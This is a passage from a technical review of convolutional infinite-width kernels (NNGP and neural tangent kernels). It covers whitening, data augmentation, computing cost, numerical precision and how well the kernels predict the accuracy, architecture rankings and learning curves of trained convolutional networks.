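On CIFAR-10, shifts of up to four pixels give about three quarters of the largest gain, and global pooling is 3 points less accurate than the best setting. On Fashion-MNIST, the best value is $c=4$, and global pooling is no better than flattening. Li and colleagues suspect that the results differ because garments in Fashion-MNIST are centred, while objects in CIFAR-10 photographs can be almost anywhere.

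The settings were compared on the test images, so the best figure in each column slightly overstates accuracy. But the accuracies rise and fall smoothly, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Depth had much less effect than the range of pooling. At $c=12$, kernels with 5, 8, 11 and 14 layers all scored between 80.3 and 80.7 percent on CIFAR-10.

### Whitening and image patches

Kernel regression first learns functions of the patterns with the most variance and gives little weight to fine details. Whitening counteracts this by making the variances more equal.

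The usual method for these kernels is regularised ZCA whitening. Let $UDU^\top$ be the eigendecomposition of the pixel covariance matrix, and $\bar\lambda$ the average of its eigenvalues. The method multiplies every image, written as a vector, by

$$W = U\,(D+\epsilon\bar\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,U^\top .$$

The final factor $U^\top$ breaks an image into its principal patterns, the middle factor rescales them, and $U$ turns the result back into an image. A smaller constant $\epsilon$ evens out the patterns' variances more. Suppose one pattern has 100 times the average variance and another has a hundredth of it, a ratio of 10,000. The ratio falls to about 910 with $\epsilon=10$, to 100 with $\epsilon=1$, and to 11 with $\epsilon=0.1$.

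Lee and colleagues found that full whitening ($\epsilon=0$) made both kernels and trained networks less accurate, probably because it amplifies patterns that are mostly noise. The best values of $\epsilon$ in their tests were 10 for the fully connected kernel and 1 for the convolutional ones.

Whitening mattered even more for the Myrtle kernels. Shankar and colleagues obtained 85.8 percent accuracy with a five-layer Myrtle kernel on whitened images and 77.7 percent on images with ordinary standardisation. About half a point of this difference comes from two other refinements, which they used only in the test with whitening.

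Li and colleagues prepared their images differently, adapting a 2011 method by Coates and colleagues. They cut 2,048 random patches of 5 × 5 pixels from the training images, whitened them and used them as the filters of an extra first layer. Feeding this layer's output into a kernel with local average pooling raised the kernel's accuracy from 80.8 to 87.3 percent, and to 88.9 percent with mirrored training images.

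The patches deserve much of the credit for that result. A comparison by Shankar and colleagues includes the patch method without a convolutional kernel, and with mirrored images it had already reached 85.6 percent. The kernel added about 3 points. Shankar and colleagues also object that this first layer depends on the training data, so the whole system is not a kernel computed directly from pixels. (Whitening uses the training images too, but only their covariance.)

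### The Myrtle kernels

Shankar and colleagues simplified a fast image classifier by David Page into the Myrtle networks, which contain only 3 × 3 convolutions, ReLUs and average pooling over 2 × 2 blocks. On whitened images, the networks' NNGP kernels scored 85.8 percent with five layers, 86.6 with seven and 87.5 with ten. Lee and colleagues' eight-layer kernel, which pools only at the end, scored 83.5. Pooling in stages therefore seems to work better than pooling once, although the Myrtle kernels also benefit from the refinements worth half a point.

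Replacing the ReLU formula with what Shankar and colleagues call a normalised Gaussian kernel raised the ten-layer result to 88.2 percent, and mirrored images raised it to 89.8. If two values have variances $q$ and $q'$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, the new formula is

$$\sqrt{qq'}\;e^{\cos\theta-1}.$$

(The printed version has the angle in place of its cosine.) It gives nearly the same similarities as ReLU for most angles. For two uncorrelated values, it gives 0.37 where ReLU gives 0.32.

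Lee and colleagues point out that the resulting kernel matches no finite network. This is because the formula doubles when one value's standard deviation doubles, and the only activations that scale this way are ReLU-like functions made of two straight lines meeting at zero, which lead to other formulas. When both variances are 1, the formula equals the expected product of $e^{u-1}$ and $e^{v-1}$, but the activation $e^{x-1}$ gives the wrong result for other variances.

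Shankar and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 test set to tune one part of the kernel method, a correction to the training labels. They predicted each training image's label from all the other training images, then subtracted $t$ times these predictions from the true labels before the final regression. They chose $t=0.3$ because it gave the highest test accuracy. The correction raised accuracy by about 0.3 points both on that test set and on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 harder images, so the tuning probably inflated the 89.8 percent accuracy very little.

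On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same kernel reached 65.3 percent, or 68.2 with mirrored images.

### Augmentation and millions of training images

A neural network can train on a newly altered image at every step with almost no extra computation, but using 20 altered copies of each image makes a kernel matrix 400 times as large.

Lee and colleagues avoided this by drawing 32 to 50 altered versions of the training set, fitting a separate regression to each and averaging the predictions. This is equivalent to setting the kernel to zero between images in different versions. Averaging raised the accuracy of the flattened NNGP kernel from 69.4 to 73.2 percent, but that of the pooled kernel only from 83.5 to 84.8 percent. The smaller gain would be expected if pooling already provides much of the benefit of shifted copies.

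Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, instead solved the whole problem in one regression. They expanded the 50,000 training images to a million with flips, small shifts and changes of colour, contrast and sharpness. In a second experiment they trained on CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracies on the real CIFAR-10 test images.

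| Kernel | One million augmented images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1 | 69.9 (2 million) |
| Flattened | 81.3 | 83.4 (5 million) |
| Myrtle, ten layers | 91.2 (tuned version) | 89.1 (1.6 million) |

The flattened kernel gained most from augmentation. Its accuracy rose to 81.3 percent, within 4 points of the pooled kernel of Lee and colleagues. This is consistent with the equivalence between pooling and training on shifted copies of the images, though the augmented copies also differed from the originals in other ways.

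Adlam and colleagues reached 91.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after searching over architectures using only 1,280 training images. The version they chose adds normalisation layers and uses the Gaussian formula. In March 2023 they described the result as the highest published accuracy for a kernel method, and it still appears to be the record for a fixed kernel on that dataset.

The synthetic images give a rough estimate of how much training data each property replaces. The fully connected kernel needed 2 million of them to match the flattened kernel trained on 45,000 real, whitened images. The flattened kernel needed 5 million to match the pooled kernel trained on 45,000. The resulting ratios of about 44 and 111 probably overstate the effect, because synthetic images are not perfect substitutes for real ones. On held-out synthetic images, the fully connected kernel reached 78.6 percent accuracy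 and the flattened kernel reached 86.5 percent.

Over the range of dataset sizes tested, the squared error fell roughly as a power of the number of examples. It fell fastest for the Myrtle kernel, next fastest for the flattened kernel, and slowest for the fully connected one, so adding data did not close the gap between them.

Adlam and colleagues also tested a Myrtle kernel on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. It classified 44.7 percent of the test images correctly.

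### NNGP or tangent kernel?

Lee and colleagues found that the NNGP kernel was usually at least as accurate as the tangent kernel on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, even though the tangent kernel describes training of every layer. The NNGP kernel also needs about half the memory and computation, and they recommend trying it first.

The difference is at most 1 point on standard and whitened images in the first table, but 2.7 points for the flattened kernel with augmentation. This last comparison is less reliable because Lee and colleagues set the noise variance to zero for the augmented kernels, whereas they tuned it separately for each kernel in the other tests. They stress elsewhere that a fair comparison needs this tuning.

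Depth affects whether the tangent kernel or the NNGP kernel is more accurate. In Li and colleagues' experiments without pooling, the tangent kernel led by 3 points with five layers (66.6 percent to 63.5), while the NNGP kernel led by 1.3 points with fourteen. With the best amount of pooling, the NNGP kernel led by less than a point on CIFAR-10, and the tangent kernel led by about 0.1 points on Fashion-MNIST.

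Shankar and colleagues reported a much larger advantage for NNGP kernels, but they compared their own Myrtle kernels on whitened images with Li and colleagues' tangent kernels, which used a different architecture and no whitening. Most of that gap is therefore weak evidence about which kind of kernel is more accurate.

### Computing time and numerical precision

Lee and colleagues report that computing a pooled kernel on all of CIFAR-10 typically takes 1,200 GPU hours. According to Adlam and colleagues, a Myrtle kernel takes about 300, because each 2 × 2 pooling step reduces the number of position pairs by a factor of 16. A simple Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels takes less than a minute, but its error is around 40 percent.

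Flattened kernels take much less compute. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues computed their 32-layer residual kernel for MNIST in 3 hours and 40 minutes on two GPUs. Solving the regression and making the predictions took another 43 seconds.

The amount of computation required helps explain why most of these experiments used small images. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet photographs, has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so a pooled kernel would need 2,401 times as much computation for each pair of images.

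With millions of images, the regression also becomes difficult. Adlam and colleagues stored only half of the kernel matrix for 5 million images, and that half took up about 100 terabytes. They split the matrix into blocks of 5,000 × 5,000 entries, which many machines could compute independently, and solved the regression by conjugate gradients. This method improves an approximate solution step by step, and each step only requires multiplying the matrix by a vector. On 1.6 million images, they also tried four approximations that required less computation, including low-rank matrices and separate regressions on parts of the data, but all were clearly less accurate.

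Pooled kernels are also sensitive to rounding errors, because of the poor conditioning discussed earlier. Suppose rounding adds a random error of size $\sigma_n$ to every entry of an $m\times m$ kernel matrix. Together these errors shift the eigenvalues by roughly $\sqrt{2m}\,\sigma_n$. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall as $C\,i^{-\alpha}$, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix is about $C\,m^{1-\alpha}$. For $\alpha>\tfrac12$, the two are equal when the number of images is

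$$m^*=\left(\frac{C}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_n}\right)^{\frac{2}{2\alpha-1}}.$$

When there are too many images, rounding errors become larger than the smallest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, which have the greatest influence on its inverse. Lee and colleagues found that pooled kernels in 32-bit arithmetic (float32) began to fail at about 10,000 images. They predict that 64-bit arithmetic would be accurate enough for around 10 billion images.

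A larger noise variance can hide the problem. Li and colleagues worked in 32-bit arithmetic with 50,000 images, but they scaled the diagonal of the matrix to 1 and added $5\times10^{-5}$ to it. Rounding errors of about $6\times10^{-8}$ would shift the eigenvalues by about $2\times10^{-5}$, less than the amount they added. Their eight-layer kernel with global pooling scored 77.9 percent, close to the 78.0 percent that Lee and colleagues got for a similar network in 64-bit arithmetic.

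Much of this work uses the Neural Tangents software of Novak and colleagues, which computes the kernels exactly. Sketching methods are faster because they avoid computing the kernel for every pair of images. They turn each image into a list of random features whose dot products approximate the kernel. Adlam and colleagues mention versions from 2021 and 2022 by Zandieh, Han and their colleagues, but chose exact kernels because sketching often loses accuracy.

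### Uses beyond image benchmarks

Convolutional kernels can suit scientific problems with moderate amounts of data. Adlam and colleagues used a pooled one-dimensional kernel to predict how mutations affect a protein in the shell of a virus used for gene therapy. They trained it on 82,000 to 284,000 variants, depending on the data split. Its rank correlation with the measured values was higher than the best earlier result on three of the six splits, with the largest improvement from 0.48 to 0.64, and slightly lower on the other three.

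More recent applications mostly use the kernels as components of other methods. *Channel Estimation by Infinite Width Convolutional Networks* (2025) applies a convolutional tangent kernel to wireless communication, where a receiver must estimate how the path between antennas has changed a signal. The kernel's input is an image-like array containing rough initial estimates.

*Implicit Target Shift in Online Learning* (2026) uses a small convolutional tangent kernel to study learning from few examples. The network has two convolutional layers, each followed by average pooling, and the experiment uses 1,024 training images and 256 test images. The kernel matrix has only about a million entries, so computation is hardly a constraint, unlike in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

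## Do the kernels predict how trained convolutional networks generalise?

A kernel that predicts how trained networks generalise should have about the same test error as a trained network of the same architecture, rank different architectures correctly, and improve as quickly as the network when given more training data. A kernel can be accurate without meeting these criteria. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected kernel closely matches the accuracy of an ensemble of trained fully connected networks, but well-trained convolutional networks usually beat their kernels. The kernels rank broad types of architecture correctly but are poor at identifying the best individual networks. In the most direct test of how error falls with more data, a convolutional network improved faster than its kernel.

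### Networks that fit every training image

Novak and colleagues compared trained networks with NNGP kernels on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. For each type of model, they chose the depth, nonlinearity, width and training settings with the best validation accuracy. Their main comparison includes only networks that classified every training image correctly, because a network that does not fit every training label does not correspond to a regression that does. The table gives test errors in percent.

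| Model | Kernel | Network fitting all training images | Any network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41.1 | 45.5 | 44.7 |
| Convolutional, unpooled, small learning rate | 32.9 | 33.3 | 22.9 |
| Convolutional, unpooled, ReLU, large learning rate | 32.9 | 24.8 | 17.6 |
| Convolutional, pooled | 22.6 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

The fully connected kernel beat the best fully connected network by more than 4 points. The unpooled convolutional kernel matched networks trained with a small learning rate to within sampling error, but ReLU networks trained with a large learning rate had an error 8 points lower. A large learning rate gave no such advantage to networks with the error function (erf) as their nonlinearity, whose best error was also 33.3 percent.

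With pooling, the trained network was almost 8 points more accurate than the kernel. Novak and colleagues evaluated only one pooled kernel, with eight ReLU layers, and compared it with the best of many trained networks. Testing more kernels would probably not have closed the gap, since the best globally pooled NNGP kernel on standard images is only about a point more accurate than theirs.

Allowing networks to miss some training labels lowered the unpooled error by another 7 to 10 points but the fully connected error by less than one. (The pooled error rose slightly, which can happen because the selection used validation images and not test images.)

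In a second comparison, all the models had eight ReLU layers and the same weight and bias variances. Trained locally connected networks performed much like their kernel. Trained convolutional networks without pooling did significantly better, even though both kinds of network have the same kernel. The kernel therefore cannot predict how both generalise. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the locally connected network had 32 channels per layer and the convolutional one had 1,024, and because Novak and colleagues chose the settings to suit trained convolutional networks.

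The kernels predicted trained networks' performance better on a smaller problem, with 500 training images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels. The networks had three hidden layers and used the error function as their activation function. As Novak and colleagues increased the number of channels to 4,096, the best trained networks often approached the accuracy of the corresponding kernels. The comparison covered convolutional and locally connected networks, with and without pooling.

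### Changing one part of training at a time

Lee and colleagues began with training conditions close to the infinite-width theory and then changed them step by step. They used the same architectures as for their kernels, with 2,048 units per fully connected layer and 512 channels per convolutional layer. In the base case, they minimised squared error by gradient descent on small batches, without weight decay. They kept the learning rate at or below a critical value, below which a very wide network trains like its linear approximation. They estimated the critical value from the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel on 16 training images.

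The table gives test accuracies in percent on standard CIFAR-10 images. "Tuned" means a single network trained with weight decay, early stopping and a learning rate chosen from a set that includes values above the critical one.

| Architecture | One network, base case | 64 networks averaged | One network, tuned | NTK | NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 58.3 | 58.6 |
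| Flattened | 60.7 | 71.3 | 77.5 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| Pooled | 80.6 | 85.2 | 82.4 | 77.0 | 78.0 |

A trained network's predictions depend partly on its random initial weights, while kernel regression predicts the mean over all initialisations. The ensemble of 64 networks is therefore the fairest comparison for the kernel. For fully connected networks, the ensemble and the tangent kernel differ by 0.2 points. Ensembles of convolutional networks beat their tangent kernels by 4.5 points with flattening and 8.2 points with pooling.

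The network results in the table use the NTK parameterisation, which stores weights of order one and divides them by the square root of the layer's width when computing the output. The standard parameterisation includes this factor in the weights. Both give the same prior over functions before training, but a gradient step changes the layers by different relative amounts. With the standard parameterisation, the flattened ensemble scored 67.3 percent, within a point of its kernel, while the pooled ensemble still beat its kernel by 7 points. The flattened kernel can therefore predict the network's accuracy closely or clearly underestimate it, depending on the parameterisation.

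Raising the learning rate above the critical value added 1 to 2 points for fully connected and pooled networks. For flattened networks, it added about 5 points with the standard parameterisation and almost nothing with the other. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, typically added 1 or 2 points on its own, though it added 8 for the fully connected network in the table. Networks trained with weight decay also no longer match the tangent kernel, because the noise term in kernel regression penalises the distance of the weights from their initial values, not from zero.

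Combining weight decay with early stopping had a much larger effect on flattened networks, raising their accuracy by 10 to 15 points. The tuned flattened network is 11 points more accurate than its kernel, while the tuned fully connected network is still 3 points less accurate than its own.

Wider networks were usually more accurate. The exception was the flattened network with the NTK parameterisation, whose accuracy peaked at an intermediate width. This is expected if the infinite-width limit is less accurate than the best finite network, since accuracy must then fall at some point as the network widens.

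Whitening the images nearly removed the gap between the kernel and trained networks with pooling. The whitened pooled NNGP kernel scored 83.5 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for a single whitened network in the base case and 84.9 percent with the standard parameterisation. This is the best evidence that a convolutional kernel can match a trained network on CIFAR-10, but the networks in this comparison used no ensembling, weight decay or large learning rate.

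Data augmentation reversed the result for fully connected networks, so the kernel's advantage over them depends on training without it. With the tuned settings and shifted and mirrored training images, fully connected networks reached 69.4 percent accuracy, flattened networks 85.6 and pooled networks 86.7. The best corresponding kernels of Lee and colleagues, which trained on a limited number of altered copies, reached 62.4, 73.2 and 84.8 percent. Even with a million augmented images, the fully connected and flattened kernels of Adlam and colleagues were less accurate than these networks.

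### Accuracy on shifted images

Two models with the same accuracy can respond differently to new kinds of image. Lee and colleagues shifted the test images by increasing distances in random directions, without retraining the networks. In one version, pixels that left one side re-entered on the other, and in another, zeros filled the gap. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

The flattened network with 512 channels lost accuracy as quickly as the fully connected network. The pooled network was the most robust. A flattened network with 128 channels and some weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly than the 512-channel one.

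The wide network's result supports the kernel account. Weight sharing without pooling has no effect on the kernel, and the trained wide network, which shared its filters, handled shifts no better than a network with no image structure. The narrow network shows that this prediction does not hold for all flattened networks. It differed from the wide network in both width and weight decay, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

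### Linearised versions of standard networks

Another way to test the kernel account is to replace a finite network by its linear approximation around the initial weights $w_0$:

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+(w-w_0)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0,x).$$

Training this linearised network is equivalent to regression with the finite network's own tangent kernel, fixed at its random starting value. Lee and colleagues averaged 64 linearised networks and got 58.0 percent for the fully connected architecture and 65.5 percent for the flattened one, close to the infinite-width kernels. The nonlinear flattened ensemble scored 71.3 percent at the same width, so finite width alone does not explain its difference from the kernel. The same comparison was not possible with pooling, because poor conditioning made the linearised pooled network train so slowly that it still misclassified more than a tenth of the training images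 after 10 million steps.

Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, tested LeNet, a small network originally built for handwritten digits, and AlexNet, a much larger network whose results on ImageNet photographs made deep learning prominent. They trained both at their usual widths and in wider versions, using squared error and the settings that worked best for the original networks. For AlexNet, they used photographs of ten kinds of snake.

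| Network | Images | Test accuracy, trained | Test accuracy, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | MNIST | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| AlexNet | Ten snake classes | 53.8 | 35.2 |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider | Ten snake classes | 57.0 | 39.2 |

At the usual width, the linearised LeNet was about as accurate on MNIST as logistic regression on the pixels. Its outputs on individual images also diverged from the original network's as soon as training began. Widening the network nearly closed the accuracy gap between the linearised and original versions on MNIST, but a gap of 13 points remained on CIFAR-10.

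Part of this gap arises because the linearised LeNet did not fit its training data, reaching only 42.9 percent accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images. The standard LeNet has about 60,000 weights, but fitting ten outputs on each of 50,000 images means solving 500,000 linear equations. The linearised network's result is therefore poor evidence about the infinite-width kernel, which can fit all the training images. The AlexNet figures are also uncertain, because each comes from one training run and a test set of 500 images, and a test set of that size gives a standard error of about 2 points.

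Samarin and colleagues also collected earlier results, including those of Arora and colleagues for 21-layer networks. With flattening, the trained network scored 75.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and the infinite-width tangent kernel scored 64.1 percent. With pooling, they scored 83.3 and 77.1 percent. These gaps of 11.5 and 6.2 points are close to those between Lee and colleagues' tuned networks and their tangent kernels. For fully connected networks, Samarin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on the full MNIST dataset in which a wide network with two hidden layers stayed close to its linearised version throughout training.

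### Ranking architectures

The kernels can rank architectures usefully even where their accuracies are wrong. In the comparisons by Novak and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, pooled models are the most accurate and fully connected models the least, both for kernels and for trained networks. The size of the differences is less reliable. Pooling adds 11 points to the NNGP kernel's accuracy in the second table above, compared with 20 points for a single network in the base case, 5 for a tuned network and 1 for a tuned network with augmentation. The kernels also predict the same accuracy for locally connected networks and unpooled convolutional ones, although the trained convolutional networks did better.

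Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Towards NNGP-guided Neural Architecture Search*, tested kernel rankings on a much larger scale. Neural architecture search looks for a good network design among many candidates, and training every candidate takes a lot of computation. They used NAS-Bench-101, a database of about 423,000 convolutional networks with their CIFAR-10 accuracies after 108 passes through the training data. For each network, they estimated the NNGP kernel from up to 32 copies with random weights, then ran kernel regression on at most 8,000 training images.

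By their formulas, one random copy with 8,000 training and 10,000 validation images needs about a seventeenth as much computation as four training passes for an average network in the database.

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. Without ties, it is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. On a sample of 1,000 networks, with only 100 training images, tau was 0.34 for the NNGP kernel, which means that it put 67 percent of pairs in the right order. Tau was at most 0.32 for the tangent kernel. With more data, the NNGP kernel matched or exceeded the tau from 4 or even 12 passes of ordinary training, using about a tenth of the computation.

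The NNGP kernel was good at separating networks above the median from those below it, often better than 12 training passes. It was worse than 12 passes at identifying the top 20, 5 or 1 percent. Park and colleagues could discard the 70 percent of networks with the lowest kernel accuracy without harming a later search based on short training runs. When they discarded 90 percent, choosing by kernel accuracy was no better than choosing at random.

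Park and colleagues also searched 10,000 network designs for mobile phones on ImageNet, nearly all of which already worked well. They fully trained the ten networks with the highest kernel accuracy, and the best of these was worse than the best of ten chosen at random. Ten networks are a small sample, but kernel accuracy also ranked the top networks only weakly on CIFAR-10.

The kernel systematically underrated networks with few or no skip connections, which also do badly early in training but catch up later. Kernel accuracy had little correlation with the number of weights, so the ranking did not simply reflect network size. All the networks in the database are convolutional, so the study doesn't show whether kernels rank fully connected designs any better.

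### Ranking by marginal likelihood

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, ranked architectures by how probable the training labels are under the prior. This probability, called the marginal likelihood, gives an upper bound on the test error. Consider a task with two classes and $m$ training images, and let $P(S)$ be the probability that a random function from the prior labels all of them correctly. Now draw a function from the prior, conditional on its labelling them correctly. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over training sets and $1-\gamma$ over such draws, its test error $\epsilon$ satisfies

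$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) < \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln m+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\frac1\gamma}{m-1}.$$

For example, if $m=10{,}000$, $P(S)=e^{-2000}$ and $\delta=\gamma=0.01$, the error is below 18.3 percent. The bound is low when the prior gives high probability to functions like the true one, and the architecture affects the bound through this prior.

The theorem applies to exact Bayesian inference. Applying it to trained networks assumes that gradient descent finds each function with roughly the probability that the Bayesian posterior assigns to it. Valle-Pérez and Louis support this assumption by citing experiments by Mingard and colleagues (2020). Valle-Pérez and Louis also had to estimate the kernels from random networks and approximate $P(S)$ numerically, so the values they computed are not guaranteed bounds.

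Valle-Pérez and Louis tested 19 architectures on five image datasets. They reduced each task to two classes and trained the networks until they fitted every label. On 1,000 images of handwritten Japanese characters, the bound correctly predicted that average pooling would give the lowest error, followed by max pooling and then no pooling. On MNIST, it closely followed the change in error as they added convolutional layers. With 15,000 training images, the bound also correlated with the test error across residual and other modern convolutional networks on all five datasets. These networks differed little in accuracy, and Valle-Pérez and Louis could not tell whether the remaining ranking errors came from the theory or from their numerical approximations.

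When they replaced some training labels with wrong ones, the bound also increased along with the test error, for both a four-layer convolutional network without pooling and a two-layer fully connected one. But the method cannot distinguish networks that differ only in width or in how they were trained, and the comparisons by Novak and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues show that those differences can change performance by more than 10 points.

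Later papers disagree about how much to infer from such results. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) says the bound works "remarkably well" at capturing the effects of architecture, model complexity and dataset size, and concludes that the marginal likelihood measures something important about a network's effective capacity. This judgement seems to rest mostly on the same experiments. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) accepts that a higher marginal likelihood can imply a stronger guarantee, but finds that the best current bounds of this general type have only limited connections to actual generalisation or to the marginal likelihood.

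The marginal likelihood can favour a model with a higher test error. It is a product of $m$ probabilities, one for each training label given the labels before it, so it reflects how well the model predicts from few examples as well as from many. The test error depends only on predictions made after all $m$. Suppose one model's error falls as $m^{-0.3}$ and another's as $2m^{-0.4}$, and that a smaller sum of errors so far means a higher marginal likelihood. The second model has the lower error from about 1,000 examples onwards, but the higher marginal likelihood only from nearly 5,000, so between those sizes the marginal likelihood would select the worse model.

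### How fast error falls with more data

For many networks, test error $\epsilon$ falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples $m$, $\epsilon\approx b\,m^{-\alpha}$. Comparing the exponents $\alpha$ avoids picking a single dataset size, which can affect which model does better.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured these exponents for a Myrtle network, the convolutional design that pools between layers. The task was to distinguish dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, the large set of synthetic images. They compared the network with its infinite-width tangent kernel and the finite network's tangent kernel at initialisation. All three used the NTK parameterisation and the same training settings, so they would make the same predictions at infinite width.

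| Model | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Finite network's initial tangent kernel | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The gap between the network and the infinite-width kernel therefore widens as the dataset grows. It also persisted when the training settings changed. The network's exponent was 0.333 with a learning rate three times higher and 0.262 with a rate ten times lower. Training on the whole dataset at each step gave 0.294, and training without momentum gave 0.310. Without early stopping, the exponent was 0.292 for the network and 0.219 for the kernel.

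The main experiment used 64 channels in the first layer. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, so even the widest was far from the kernel's 0.213. With 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell as the width grew, then rose towards the kernel's. The rise was clearer in a second task, in which Vyas and colleagues trained networks with up to 4,096 channels on 1,000 images to decide whether a house number was odd or even. Lee and colleagues likewise found that flattened networks did best at an intermediate width.

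Vyas and colleagues do not claim that the gap appears for every dataset and architecture. They compared each network only with its own tangent kernels, so a different kernel might improve as fast as the network. Their experiments on exponents did not include fully connected networks.

For fully connected networks, the available evidence suggests that the kernel does predict generalisation. Valle-Pérez and Louis describe work by Bordelon and colleagues (2020), who predicted the learning curve of a fully connected network on MNIST from the eigenvalues of its tangent kernel. The prediction closely followed the measured error. However, estimating the eigenvalues required a sample of images larger than the training set, and MNIST is an easy dataset on which linearised convolutional networks can also do well.

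Valle-Pérez and Louis themselves reached a more favourable conclusion about convolutional kernels than Vyas and colleagues did. They show that if the error of Bayesian inference falls as $b\,m^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, their bound should fall with the same exponent. Each new label reduces $\ln P(S)$ by roughly the current error, provided the model is rarely both confident and wrong. Adding these terms gives

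$$\ln\frac1{P(S)}\approx\sum_{j=1}^{m} b\,j^{-\alpha}\approx\frac{b}{1-\alpha}\,m^{1-\alpha}.$$

Dividing by $m$ gives the original error multiplied by $1/(1-\alpha)$, or about 1.4 for $\alpha=0.3$.

In their experiments, the bound's exponents correlated well with those of the trained networks' error across the 19 architectures and five datasets. The exponents varied mostly between datasets and were usually similar for architectures tested on the same data. The fully connected network was an exception on MNIST and on the Japanese characters, where its exponent differed clearly from those of the convolutional networks. The bound also predicted this difference, though Valle-Pérez and Louis had no explanation for it.

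These results are compatible with those of Vyas and colleagues. A correlation across datasets shows that the kernel can be used to identify which tasks have steeper learning curves, even if its exponent differs from the network's on each task. Valle-Pérez and Louis report that the exponents fitted to their bound deviated from the measured ones, which they attribute to numerical approximation. They also used the NNGP kernel, while Vyas and colleagues used tangent kernels. Measuring the exponents of a network, its NNGP kernel and its tangent kernel on the same large dataset would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of kernel, but none of these studies did so.

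## Why do trained convolutional networks outperform their kernels?

The best-supported explanation is that a trained convolutional network adapts its features to the labels, which a fixed kernel cannot do. Weight sharing makes this adaptation effective because the same filters are trained on every position in the image. Large learning rates, weight decay and early stopping widen the gap in practice. The detailed theory mostly covers shallow or linear networks without pooling, so it explains the advantage of flattened networks better than that of pooled ones.

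### A fixed kernel cannot learn features

In an infinitely wide Bayesian network with the usual scaling of the weights, the architecture and the weight variances fix the kernel before the network sees any data. The labels affect the predictions, but not the similarity that the kernel assigns to two images. *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2023) traces this criticism of infinitely wide networks to work by David MacKay in 1998 and to *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2020). The 2020 paper adds that a fixed kernel rules out transfer learning, in which a network learns features from a large dataset such as ImageNet and reuses them on a task with less data.

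Aitchison's simplest example is a linear network with four inputs, $H$ hidden units and ten outputs. If $W$ is the matrix of first-layer weights, the outputs given $W$ are a Gaussian process with kernel

$$\frac1H\,x^\top W W^\top x' .$$

The first-layer weights are therefore adjustable parameters of the kernel. As $H$ grows, $WW^\top/H$ approaches a fixed multiple of the identity matrix, and the weights can no longer adjust the kernel. Aitchison generated data that did not fit the prior, in one case by multiplying the inputs of the true network by 100 and in another by setting all but one of them to zero. In both cases, predictions were best at a finite $H$. The first case is weak evidence against infinite width, since a larger weight variance would correct most of the mismatch.

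A second experiment trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Before training, the similarities between images in each block of layers correlated strongly with those of the infinite-width kernel. After training, the correlation was only about 0.5 in the first block and almost zero in the last. The similarities instead matched the labels increasingly well in later blocks, as images of the same class became more alike.

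This experiment shows that the features change, but not that the change causes the higher accuracy. Fully connected networks of ordinary width can also change their features, yet they do no better than their kernels on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. A complete explanation must account for why feature learning helps convolutional networks more.

### Training outside the kernel regime

Some of the gap comes from how practitioners train networks. Aitchison's analysis of deep linear fully connected networks suggests one reason weight decay matters even in wide networks. Training with weight decay searches for the most probable weights given the data, while Bayesian inference averages over all plausible weights.

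Let $K_0$ be the matrix of similarities between the inputs and $K_{\text{out}}$ the same matrix for the labels. With the most probable weights, hidden layer $\ell$ of $L$ has, up to a scale factor, the similarity matrix

$$K_\ell=\bigl(K_{\text{out}}K_0^{-1}\bigr)^{\ell/(L+1)}K_0 ,$$

whatever the width. The layers thus move step by step from the inputs to the labels. With Bayesian averaging, every $K_\ell$ approaches $K_0$ once the width is much larger than the number of outputs. Aitchison warns that the extra flexibility of the most probable weights could also lead to overfitting, so the formula does not predict when weight decay improves accuracy.

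Whether leaving the kernel regime helps depends on the architecture. *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects* (Naveh and Ringel, 2021) cites studies in which convolutional networks classified images better when they learned features. *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that infinitely wide fully connected networks, which do not learn features, outperform finite ones.

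Convolutional networks can outperform their kernels without unusual training settings. The convolutional ensembles that Lee and colleagues trained with small learning rates and no weight decay still beat their tangent kernels. Bayesian networks with finitely many channels can also beat the NNGP kernel, and theorists can analyse these networks in more detail.

### A linear network that shares its filters

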